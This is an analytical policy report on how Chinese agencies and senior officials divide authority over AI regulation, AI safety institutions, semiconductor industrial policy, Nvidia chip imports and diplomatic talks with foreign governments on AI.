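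The dates don't show whether companies or the other agencies got the draft softened. The consultation closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May, but they did not appear until 10 July. If the CAC approved the finished text in May, the main concessions came quickly, and the other agencies had either won them by then or never needed to. If the six other agencies were still negotiating in June, the softening happened between approval and publication. Pressure from companies is also hard to separate from pressure from agencies, because a company that disliked the draft would naturally complain to MIIT.

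Sun and Zeng say that the CAC plays a less prominent role in the final version, but its later record suggests only a limited setback. The CAC lost the power to write rules for the whole government alone, but it has remained the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, and the 2023 measures still run through its registration system.

### The NDRC as coordinator

The agreed text was also an early sign of a change in how the ministries work together on AI. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT exposed the gap with the United States, the leadership reconsidered how tightly to control technology companies, which it had been punishing since 2020. As part of that rethink, it apparently told the NDRC, which had played only a limited part in AI until then, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

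Nobody in the Chinese government has announced this. Sheehan's account rests on conversations, supported by two pieces of public evidence. He acknowledges that he has no document, no description of how the coordination works, and no measure of how well it works. The only mechanism he mentions is the vice chair's working group, which he heard about but could not confirm.

The NDRC's presence on AI regulations is better evidence of its influence than its place in the list of issuing agencies. It has come second on key texts since mid-2023, but the six agencies after the CAC in the 2023 measures follow the State Council's usual order for listing departments, which also puts the NDRC before the education, science, industry and public security ministries. Its presence on the 2023 measures was new, because the CAC had issued its deepfake rules a few months earlier with only MIIT and the Ministry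 of Public Security. The NDRC does not sign every AI regulation, however. The CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator issued the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content without it.

The AI Plus plan is better evidence because the State Council officially gave the NDRC the job of leading and coordinating it across government. According to Asia Society's study of China's rules for general-purpose AI, the name comes from a distinction Chinese industry experts drew between "+AI", where a company adds AI to one task, and "AI+", where the company rebuilds its work around AI. The State Council adopted the idea as national policy in August 2025, with targets that include more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

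In October 2026 MIIT, not the NDRC, announced that it was drafting measures to bring AI into manufacturing. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】工信部* (2026), a Hong Kong report, the ministry promised industrial data sets, specialised models for factories and careful trials of industrial agents, which would be rolled out more widely only once they had matured. This looks like the normal division of labour under a coordinating agency, with the NDRC leading the overall plan and each ministry writing the part for its own sector.

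So the NDRC probably coordinates AI policy on how to spread and supply the technology. There is much less evidence that it coordinates safety rules. Asia Society's analysts note that the NDRC isn't primarily a technical agency and that its AI work focuses on data centres and industry, not the safety of the most advanced models. An American official who asked it about model testing would likely be referred to someone else.

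### How China got a safety institute that nobody owns

The agencies coordinated differently when they had to decide which of them would control a new institute. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A year later, the United States was to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign experts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute to be considered for an invitation.

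Chinese scientists who worried about AI risk had already begun to push for a Chinese AI safety institute. At a June 2024 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. In July the party's Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system, without saying which risks it meant. Groups then began competing for the role of national institute. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, found new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and several websites that claimed to represent China's safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and presented a similar national network at the United Nations in September. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy were also competing to control the new body.

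China had no official institute when the international network met in November. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. The most surprising member was a second MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suspect that its role was to represent industry or handle administration.

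The association does not test models itself, though several of its members do. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and phone number belonged to Tsinghua. Its name is also a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Sheehan's account suggests that the agencies chose a network because they could not agree on which of them should be in charge, and Singer and colleagues add that a network spared the government from picking a winner. But Canada, France and India also spread the job over several existing institutions, so the form alone is weak evidence of infighting in Beijing. The delay suggests infighting more strongly, because China cared about the deadline and still missed it by three months.

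The government's tie to the association is also known only through hearsay. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who introduced it in Paris, said only that it had government support. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the NDRC might be behind it, and in 2026 Sheehan wrote that he and others had been told it was under the NDRC. The two accounts are not quite independent, since Sheehan commented on drafts of the earlier paper and works at the same think tank. If they are right, the NDRC gained nominal control of the association, but the expertise stayed with its members, including two institutes that belong to MIIT.

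### TC260 and the AI Safety Governance Framework

The CAC has shaped policy on severe AI risks without a new regulation. In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework, and on 15 September 2025 it issued version 2.0. CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The contributors included leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

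The document classifies nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. Version 2.0 gives far more attention than its predecessor to freely downloadable models, whose flaws can spread to everything developers build on them. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep such sensitive material out of training data. To reduce the risk of people losing control of an advanced system, it calls for humans to keep the final decision and proposes circuit breakers for extreme situations.

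For defects in open models, the framework offers little more than a call for better assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It also does not identify which of its risks matter most, and the CAC's binding rules have so far been overwhelmingly about content.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, but technical standards could make parts of it binding. Four months after the first version, TC260 set out the standards needed to put the framework into practice, and some of them, on labelling, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's capability, purpose and number of users. Sheehan reports that WG9, a new TC260 working group on AI safety, is leading many of the new standards.

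The framework is also a coordination tool. It calls for regulators in other sectors to adopt its grading system and adapt it to their own fields. A health or transport ministry that does so will be using the CAC's categories without the CAC having ordered it to. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that this is how the agency keeps its influence while the government is wary of new binding law. The argument is persuasive, though the framework was also meant for foreign readers, since both versions came with official English translations.

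A third version may already exist. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, dates it to September 2026 and says it extends to AI agents. That date would fit the annual pattern, but a short article on a small news site is weak evidence. Mills also reports that the CAC penalised apps in 2026, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking the labelling rules.

### New rules in 2026

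On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and MOST, two agencies that had been less prominent, issued the year's most consequential draft. It proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI systems that are highly capable of cyberattack or self-replication, and of models trained on the most sensitive category of data. Companies would need a licence to export technology for frontier models, defined as models that have at least two trillion parameters, were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, or are in the top ten of a leading ranking.

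A ministry spokesperson justified the curbs on safety grounds, citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could receive automatic licences. How burdensome the system becomes depends on how officials use those automatic licences.

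Until there is a final decision, companies must register any such export before it takes place. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. That seems right, and it suggests that the two ministries did not clearly know at the start what Chinese AI companies send abroad.

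MOFCOM has maintained the export list since 2001 but is not a technical body, and its co-issuer, MOST, can supply some of the scientific judgement. The CAC did not co-issue the proposal, although one of the proposal's tests is whether a model was trained on "important data", a category the CAC defines. Jointly issued proposals therefore don't always include every agency with a stake. The CAC may have commented privately, but the published draft doesn't show it.

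Other bodies acted separately. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued its first comprehensive guidance on AI disputes. It tells judges to generally hold a company liable only if it was at fault, and to consider what precautions it took, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026). A November draft from the National Data Administration would extend the agency's system of data property rights to data used in AI. A developer in China therefore had to keep track of proposals or guidance from four different authorities within three months.

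### The AI law that has not arrived

A general AI law could bring these efforts together, and Chinese officials have spoken of one for years. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The State Council went further on 11 May, promising in its annual plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated by National Law Review. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power, algorithms and major applications among the subjects the legislation would cover.

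In early November officials were still describing much the same list, with no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg and other outlets. On 6 November the legislature passed several laws, none of them on AI, but it did ratify the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 4 December Greenberg Traurig's lawyers wrote that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

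One likely reason is that the subjects on the list belong to different agencies. Data falls to the National Data Administration and the CAC, computing power to the NDRC and MIIT, and algorithms to the CAC. A statute would have to say which of them is in charge, and that would be difficult to undo. Joint rules let all the agencies sign and postpone that decision. The other possible reason is that leaders want AI to drive growth and see no hurry to bind the industry by law. According to Geopolitechs, the government has become much more cautious about AI rules since its early enthusiasm, and academic debate about AI governance seems to have little effect on policy. Both reasons may apply, and no public evidence shows which matters more.

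The legislature is dealing with AI one sector at a time. Xinhua reported that the draft road traffic law sent to legislators in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The Ministry of Public Security alone is in charge of the text, which makes it much easier to write than a law for AI as a whole. For chatbots and other generative services, the main national text is still the "interim" measures that seven agencies signed in 2023.

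## Who runs semiconductor policy?

China's leadership has preferred to put one vice premier in charge of the whole effort on the chips that run AI models, whereas seven agencies had to sign the main rules on generative AI. Ma Kai held the role in the mid-2010s, when he led a national leading group for the chip industry with a panel of twelve experts to advise it, according to a history of the industry in American Affairs. Liu He held it later, and Ding Xuexiang holds it now. Below them, ministries have competed over money and which companies to back.

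### Liu He's two jobs

Liu became a vice premier in 2018 and led the trade talks with the first Trump administration. That year the State Council also reorganised its leading group on science and technology and made him its deputy head. Leng's *New big role for trade war negotiator Liu He on tech panel* counted four senior economic posts that Liu now held and suggested that the new one could give him more leverage with Washington. According to the South China Morning Post, Liu also took over a second technology group that year, which had coordinated reform of the research system since 2012, mostly out of public view.

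His link to chips became public through that second group in May 2021, when a government statement reported that he had led one of its meetings on next-generation chip technologies. A month later Bloomberg, in a story that the Taipei Times carried, cited unnamed people who said Xi had picked Liu to lead work on "third-generation" chips, which use newer materials than silicon. One of them said Liu also oversaw projects on Chinese chip-design software and on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing process behind the most advanced chips. On 2 March 2023, two weeks before he left office, Liu met chipmakers to discuss how to help them. Trivium China's *New semiconductor coordination body in the works* (2023) described him as the official in charge of the government's semiconductor portfolio.

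For five years, Liu both dealt with the Americans and oversaw much of China's technology policy. But he was only the deputy head of the larger group, and his chip assignment became public more than a year after he had signed the first-phase trade deal in January 2020. Still, American officials who raised technology with him were talking to someone who knew what sanctions were doing to Chinese companies and had some authority over the response.

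The reorganisation of March 2023 separated Liu's two jobs. Ding's new science commission absorbed both of his technology groups, according to Asia Society, while He Lifeng took over the talks with Washington.

### Ding Xuexiang's chip group

Ding holds an official post at the science commission, but his semiconductor role is unofficial. Paul Triolo reported in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (American Affairs, November 2024) that Ding led a separate leading small group on semiconductors, which approved mergers in the industry and coordinated with the science commission. *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) adds that "Ding's office", presumably the group's standing staff, formally opened only in 2025. It issued few directives at first and took time to establish its authority, but by early 2026 it had become in practice the centre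 of chip policy.

Triolo relies on conversations with unnamed people in the industry. He also argues that American export controls have failed, which might bias his view of how fast Chinese chipmakers are advancing but gives him little reason to invent a leading group.

Official sources are scarce partly because Beijing discourages people from talking. In May 2024 the industry's main association warned insiders against giving technical information to the media and outside consultants. In October 2025 MOFCOM put TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see who made them, on its list of unreliable foreign entities. Triolo says it did so because the company had reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei designs through a third party.

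| Body | Part in chip policy | Vice premier above it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Approves major projects for central funding | Ding Xuexiang | Official notices |
| Leading group on semiconductors | Coordinates ministries, approves mergers | Ding Xuexiang | Unnamed industry sources |
| NDRC | Plans the industry, runs a new venture fund | Ding Xuexiang | Official statements on funding, unnamed sources on its chip and AI teams |
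| MIIT | Regulates manufacturers, oversees the "Big Fund" | Zhang Guoqing | Official for the ministry, unnamed sources for its disputes |
| MOFCOM | Controls exports of chip materials | He Lifeng | Official notices |

The science commission works mainly through research funding. Under a notice that the finance and science ministries issued in December 2023, central grants to local governments give priority to major projects that the commission has approved. The notice also favours regional innovation clusters, which Triolo thinks will include chipmaking centres such as Shanghai.

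### The NDRC's chip and AI teams

Most of the detailed work seems to happen at the NDRC. Xiangli Bin, a vice chairman, oversees its semiconductor team. He spent his earlier career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he led research in precision electronics and optics, which is one of the hardest parts of building a lithography machine. He also handles many of the other "choke point" technologies, the government's term for goods that foreign countries can cut off.

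A newer AI group at the NDRC works under another vice chair, Huang Ru. Triolo heard about both teams from industry observers in 2025 and thinks the AI group is gaining importance because chip policy and AI policy increasingly overlap. Sheehan was told that an unnamed vice chair leads a cross-government working group on AI. This may be Huang, but neither account confirms it. Ding's chip office is probably at the NDRC too, since the agency has offices for chip policy and shares Ding's views on the subject.

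On 22 May 2026 the NDRC's spokesman, Li Chao, said the agency was guiding Chinese AI models to adapt to Chinese computing chips, according to a weekly digest for China's information security industry. Developers that follow this advice have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips, which is expensive for them but gives Huawei and other Chinese chip designers customers.

### The fight over Huawei

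The NDRC and MIIT disagreed about how to organise the industry. The NDRC wanted to give Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company, a free hand to lead it. MIIT preferred to let a state investment fund set priorities and support a broad range of companies. By 2024 the NDRC appeared to have won, and one industry observer in Shanghai told Triolo that it had "basically given Huawei a blank check".

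Huawei is now at the centre of a network of roughly two thousand companies. It is building its own chip factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan, and Shenzhen's city government backs some of the main suppliers. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has given Huawei most of its capacity for advanced chips under pressure from the central authorities, although many of the large AI chips are defective. Other companies complain that Huawei poaches their engineers, and MIIT and its fund still think Huawei has too much influence.

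Ding's rank probably helped settle the matter, because he backed the NDRC's position and outranks Zhang Guoqing, who oversees MIIT. Triolo also thinks Xi sees Huawei as the company most likely to deliver breakthroughs. If so, the outcome may reflect Xi's preference more than Ding's authority over other ministries.

### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state investment fund that almost everyone calls the Big Fund, began in September 2014 under the guidance of MIIT and the Ministry of Finance. By 2023 it had raised about 45 billion dollars and invested in scores of companies, including SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2023).

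The fund had also become an embarrassment. Top leaders, frustrated that years of spending had not replaced foreign chips, ordered corruption investigations. Some analysts said the fund was less accountable because it kept its investment standards secret. In March 2023 it replaced its president, Ding Wenwu, who should not be confused with the vice premier.

The third phase of the fund has 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars), but Triolo found that it was slow to spend the money because officials remained wary after the scandals and the leadership was still rearranging oversight. The fund may now be investing more widely. The same industry digest summarised Chinese media reports from late May 2026 that the fund would lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, at a valuation of 45 billion dollars before the new money. There was no official announcement. If the reports are right, a fund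 under MIIT's oversight was preparing to become a major investor in one of China's leading AI laboratories while the NDRC coordinated AI policy.

MIIT's other disadvantage has been turnover. Xiao Yaqing lost the minister's job in 2022 and was later punished for taking bribes. His successor, Jin Zhuanglong, disappeared from public view in December 2024. On 28 February 2025 the ministry announced, without giving a reason, that Li Lecheng, the governor of Liaoning province, had replaced Jin as its party secretary, as Bloomberg's *China abruptly replaces tech czar behind AI and chip push* (2025) reported. Jin formally remained minister because only the legislature can remove a minister. Li later became minister as well, and left for Anhui in September 2026. The NDRC has kept the same head, Zheng Shanjie, through the departures of both Jin and Li.

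### The money in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The NDRC now has its own fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which started in December 2025. It aims to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan (about 144 billion dollars) for young companies in chips, AI and similar fields. A finance ministry official said it would invest for 15 to 20 years, far longer than most venture funds. Its remit partly overlaps with the Big Fund's.

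On 6 March 2026, as the legislature met to approve the plan for 2026 to 2030, Zheng said at a press conference that the government would invest hundreds of billions of yuan, possibly up to a trillion, in integrated circuits, commercial satellites and computing power. In Caixin Global's *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026), the analyst Gu Wenjun called the public commitment unprecedented because officials had previously kept quiet about chip spending to avoid provoking foreign governments.

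The commentary's title is misleading, though, because Zheng's figure covered three industries and he didn't break it down. It is also unclear how much of the money is new, since the sum matches the venture fund's target and the two may overlap. The need for investment is clear, since Gu put Chinese contract chipmakers at under 12 percent of the world's capacity and Chinese memory makers at under 6 percent.

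The plan's targets for the industry are also ambitious. Before the plan was adopted, Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) reported in *Semiconductors* that its targets included half of the world's capacity for older types of chips by 2030 and breakthroughs in manufacturing at 3 to 5 nanometres, close to the most advanced chips now on sale. They also note that of the ten priority industries in an earlier plan, Made in China 2025, only chips missed the government's targets. The published version of the new plan, in passages reprinted by China Electronics News, calls for faster breakthroughs in key components and special materials.

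### Ding visits Huawei's laboratory

On the evening of 8 May 2026, five days before Trump was due in China, state television showed Ding talking to Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, in the basic chip technology laboratory at the company's Shanghai research campus. Deng reported in *Huawei's secretive chip lab featured on prime-time TV ahead of Trump's trip* that the laboratory had never appeared on national television before.

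The official accounts left out details. According to Central News Agency's *Ding Xuexiang Investigates Huawei Chip Basic Technology Laboratory* (2026), a Taiwanese report, the broadcast did not disclose what the two men discussed. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for enhanced basic research, original innovation* (2026), the English version for foreign readers, did not mention Huawei. It described a tour of Fujian, Shanghai and Beijing, and said only that Ding "encouraged leading tech companies to make original breakthroughs".

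The timing looks like a message to Washington that sanctions would not stop Huawei. In September 2025, the company had similarly published a three-year plan for its AI chips the day before a Xi-Trump phone call. But the visit also had a domestic reason. Ding's tour, which included universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the battery maker CATL, followed up on a meeting on basic research that Xi had held on 30 April. The broadcast is the best official evidence that Ding personally oversees chips and supports Huawei's role.

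Ding is also responsible for the data centres that use the chips. On 17 May he inspected a computing facility in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, and called for stronger central planning of a national computing network, according to iChongqing's *Chinese Vice Premier Calls for Accelerating National Integrated Computing Network* (2026).

### Minerals, chips and the split with He Lifeng

Other officials handle the external side of the industry. MOFCOM controls exports of materials that foreign chipmakers need, including gallium, germanium and antimony, as well as graphite and rare earths. Exporters must apply for licences, so the ministry can delay or refuse shipments to particular buyers. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, the ministry planned to issue general licences for civilian customers while restricting military ones.

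He Lifeng can bargain with these controls because trade is part of his portfolio. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, China deferred its newest and broadest rare earth controls for a year. The United States did the same with a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. MERICS, a German research institute on China, also recorded a one-year suspension of Chinese controls on critical minerals that November. The exchange was fairly simple because MOFCOM and the US Commerce Department each had a rule it could suspend.

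He Lifeng would find it harder to deliver an agreement on chips themselves. If Washington wanted Beijing to buy a certain number of American processors or limit subsidies to Chinese factories, he would be negotiating over programmes that Ding runs. Liu He could have judged the consequences of such a promise himself, but He Lifeng would have to ask Ding, who outranks him, or take the matter to Xi.

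He has an ally in Zheng, whose agency houses the chip team, and a single official in charge of both minerals and chips might be tempted to protect the chip programme at the expense of a deal. But dividing the two subjects between officials adds at least one round of consultation in Beijing to any deal that trades minerals for chips.

### Who told Chinese companies whether to buy Nvidia chips?

Between 2024 and 2026 Beijing also had to decide how many American AI chips its companies should import. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new export controls, four Chinese industry associations urged companies to reconsider buying American chips. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* notes that the party controls all such associations. The statements therefore let the party discourage purchases without a government order that Washington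 could challenge.

The agencies intervened more directly in 2025. In July the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security flaws in the chip. In August the Financial Times reported that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had all discouraged companies from buying it. In September China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. In November, according to a Reuters report that Duchâtel and colleagues cite, officials told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete.

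In December 2025 Washington allowed sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. The following month Chinese customs told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. But in late January, while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting China, the government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to four sources in a Reuters story published in Greek by Liberal.gr as *Η Κίνα ενέκρινε τις αγορές των τσιπ H200 της Nvidia*. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. Officials had told the companies to buy only when necessary, and had discussed making them buy a set share of Chinese chips with every order.

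No H200 chips had arrived by May. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which also relies on Reuters, reported that Washington had cleared ten buyers but that companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Unspecified changes on the American side had reportedly prompted the guidance. Chinese officials also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through American territory so that Washington could collect its 25 percent share of the sales.

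In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licences that officials granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

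At least five agencies took part in this episode. The CAC raised security concerns, the market regulator used antitrust law, customs stopped shipments, and the NDRC and MIIT advised companies. Apart from customs, these agencies answer to three different leaders, Cai Qi, Ding and Zhang, and none answers to He Lifeng, who was meeting the Americans.

The reversals could mean that the agencies disagreed, with some defending Chinese chipmakers and others listening to AI companies that were short of computing power. A simpler reading is that officials had one policy throughout, to import as few chips as AI developers could manage with, and kept adjusting the number. The January instruction to buy only when necessary and the July requirement to justify each purchase both fit this reading. The January ban at the border also fits if customs was holding shipments until someone senior had decided. The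 press reports don't identify that person, and they describe companies learning of the H200 decisions through meetings and private guidance, with no published rule that a foreign negotiator could have cited.

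## How does Beijing choose who meets a foreign government on AI?

Beijing publishes no rules for choosing which officials meet foreign governments. Outsiders infer them from who appeared at past meetings, whom Beijing declined to send, and what unnamed officials have told newspapers. Six considerations recur: formal rank, precedent, how Beijing classifies the subject, what a meeting would signal, whether Xi trusts the official, and whether the party will let foreigners meet that person. On AI, these considerations often favour different people. The other government also has some influence, because the two sides negotiate over whom they will face as well as the agenda, as Sheehan notes.

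### Rank

Officials normally meet foreigners of similar standing. In November 2026, for instance, Defence Minister Dong Jun met the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, on the first visit to Britain by a Chinese defence minister in 26 years, according to News' *Chinese, British defense chiefs hold 1st talks in UK in 26 years* (2026).

Similar standing is harder to define when two governments are structured differently. The US Treasury Secretary's formal equivalent is China's finance minister, who ranks a step below the vice premier supervising him and several other ministers. Yet vice premiers have dealt with Treasury Secretaries since 2006, when Wu Yi began a regular dialogue with Henry Paulson. Wang Qishan later dealt with Timothy Geithner, Wang Yang with Jack Lew, and Liu He with Steven Mnuchin. He Lifeng dealt with Janet Yellen and now deals with Scott Bessent.

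The reason is probably practical. Washington has no official between a cabinet secretary and the vice president who oversees several economic departments. In Beijing, a finance minister cannot speak for the central bank, MOFCOM or the NDRC, while a vice premier can at least convene them. He Lifeng formally outranks both Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, but his title of "lead person" avoids the question of rank because it describes a task. He was already using the title in December 2025, when he held a video call with both of them, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

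Pairing a vice premier with a cabinet secretary began as a mismatch in rank, but after 20 years it is expected. None of the five vice premiers who led these talks was on the Politburo Standing Committee at the time. Ding Xuexiang is, so pairing him with a cabinet secretary would widen the gap by another step.

### Precedent

An existing channel is easier to use than a new one because the staff on both sides know each other, the next meeting is often already planned, and protocol is already settled. Sheehan called He Lifeng the most logical counterpart for the 2026 AI dialogue largely because Bessent appeared to be leading for Washington and the two already met often. On this view, Washington chose its lead first, and precedent then favored He as the Chinese lead.

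Ding also has a standing channel, but it is with the European Union and concerns climate. Since 2023 he has co-chaired the High-Level Environment and Climate Dialogue with an executive vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body: first Frans Timmermans, then Maroš Šefčovič in 2024 and Teresa Ribera in 2025. Han Zheng led the Chinese side when he was executive vice premier, and Ding took over when he succeeded Han in that post.

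The climate dialogue shows that a Standing Committee member can hold regular talks with a foreign official who doesn't lead a government. It is weaker evidence that Ding would do so with Washington, because an executive vice-president ranks directly below the Commission's president and is a closer match for Ding than a Treasury Secretary would be. The climate dialogue also meets about once a year, and AI incidents may need attention much more often.

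### The dispute over the defence secretary's counterpart

In the military channel, protocol paired the Americans with China's defence minister, who had too little power because the role mainly involves relations with foreign militaries. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and its vice chairmen are the most senior officers under Xi.

Lloyd Austin, who became US defence secretary in January 2021, therefore wanted to speak to Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman and Politburo member, rather than the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who was not in the Politburo. In May the Financial Times reported that Beijing had refused three times. An unnamed American official said the vice chairman was the "appropriate counterpart", according to a summary in the American Foreign Policy Council bulletin *Beijing Rebuffs Pentagon Requests for Austin-Xu Talks* (2021).

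A Chinese military source gave Chan the opposite account in *China rejected Lloyd Austin's phone calls*. The source said that Wei was Austin's counterpart under protocol, that the Pentagon had understood this under Austin's predecessors, and that the request to speak to Xu had offended the defence ministry. Both accounts are anonymous, but they agree that Austin asked for Xu and that Beijing refused.

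Each side could cite precedent. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that James Mattis, one of Austin's predecessors, had met Xu only three years earlier. But American defence secretaries had usually spoken to Wei, most recently in August 2020, the Los Angeles Times (2022) reported. Austin gave way in April 2022 and spoke to Wei.

Beijing was less strict about rank with American diplomats in the same months. In March 2021 it sent Yang Jiechi, who outranked the foreign minister, to meet the US Secretary of State and national security adviser in Alaska. The meeting went badly, and experts told Chan that contacts between the two governments almost stopped afterwards. Beijing's protocol objection to Austin's request was probably sincere, but it was also convenient when Beijing had little wish to talk.

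Three years later, on 29 August 2024, Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, received the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. The two planned a telephone call between theatre commanders, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). No American official had met a vice chairman since 2018, according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping meets Jake Sullivan*. Sullivan did not run a defence ministry, so Beijing could grant the meeting without conceding anything about who Austin's counterpart was. That November, Dong Jun, by then the defence minister and so the counterpart Beijing had insisted on, declined to meet Austin. It was the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.

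Other countries' defence ministers have found it easier to meet a vice chairman. Zhang Shengmin, the only remaining vice chairman, met Vietnam's minister on 16 September 2026 (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam seeks stronger defence ties with partners at 13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum*) and Russia's on 3 November (Xinhua, *Senior Chinese military official meets Russian defense minister*, 2026). Both countries are on close terms with China, and Vietnam's armed forces also answer to a party commission, so the vice chairman has a natural counterpart there.

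A simpler pattern may be that Beijing treats the vice chairman as a senior host whom visitors may be taken to see, and the defence minister as the official who takes calls. Mattis, Sullivan and the Vietnamese and Russian ministers all saw a vice chairman in person in Beijing, while Austin had asked for a telephone call. Chinese leaders have long handled access this way. Richard Nixon flew to Beijing in 1972 without a fixed appointment with Mao Zedong and was summoned to see him within hours of landing. Four meetings are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that an official who wants to reach the more powerful figure should agree to meet the formal counterpart and travel to Beijing.

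The more powerful official may not last, though. Mint reports that the party has since expelled Zhang Youxia, whom it accused of disloyalty and forming factions. The party also expelled Wei Fenghe, the formal counterpart, in 2024, so insisting on meeting him would not have been safer.

### How Beijing classifies the subject

AI can count as trade, science, security or diplomacy, and each label involves a different ministry. In September 2026 a Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, placed the AI discussions within economic and trade consultations, which made He Lifeng the obvious choice to lead them. A week later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the same dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's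 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A diplomat could just as well have led a dialogue described that way.

The label also affects what the two sides leave out. Greer said that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The talks took place in a trade channel, even though they excluded the most contentious trade measure affecting AI.

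The Foreign Ministry has its own AI official, the Coordinator for AI Affairs. Sheehan reports that the title belongs to the chief of the Department of Arms Control, which the ministry assigned to coordinate AI policy. Sun Xiaobo used the title in July 2026 at a press conference for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026). He still held it on 20 and 21 August, when he told a meeting in Xi'an that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends the* (2026).

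On these two occasions, Sun talked publicly about helping developing countries build AI capacity and using the technology for good. His remarks don't support the idea that the ministry regards AI as a weapons problem, which the choice of a coordinator from the arms control department might suggest. The department's experience would matter more if talks turned to verifying limits on dangerous systems, the sort of question arms control diplomats know how to negotiate.

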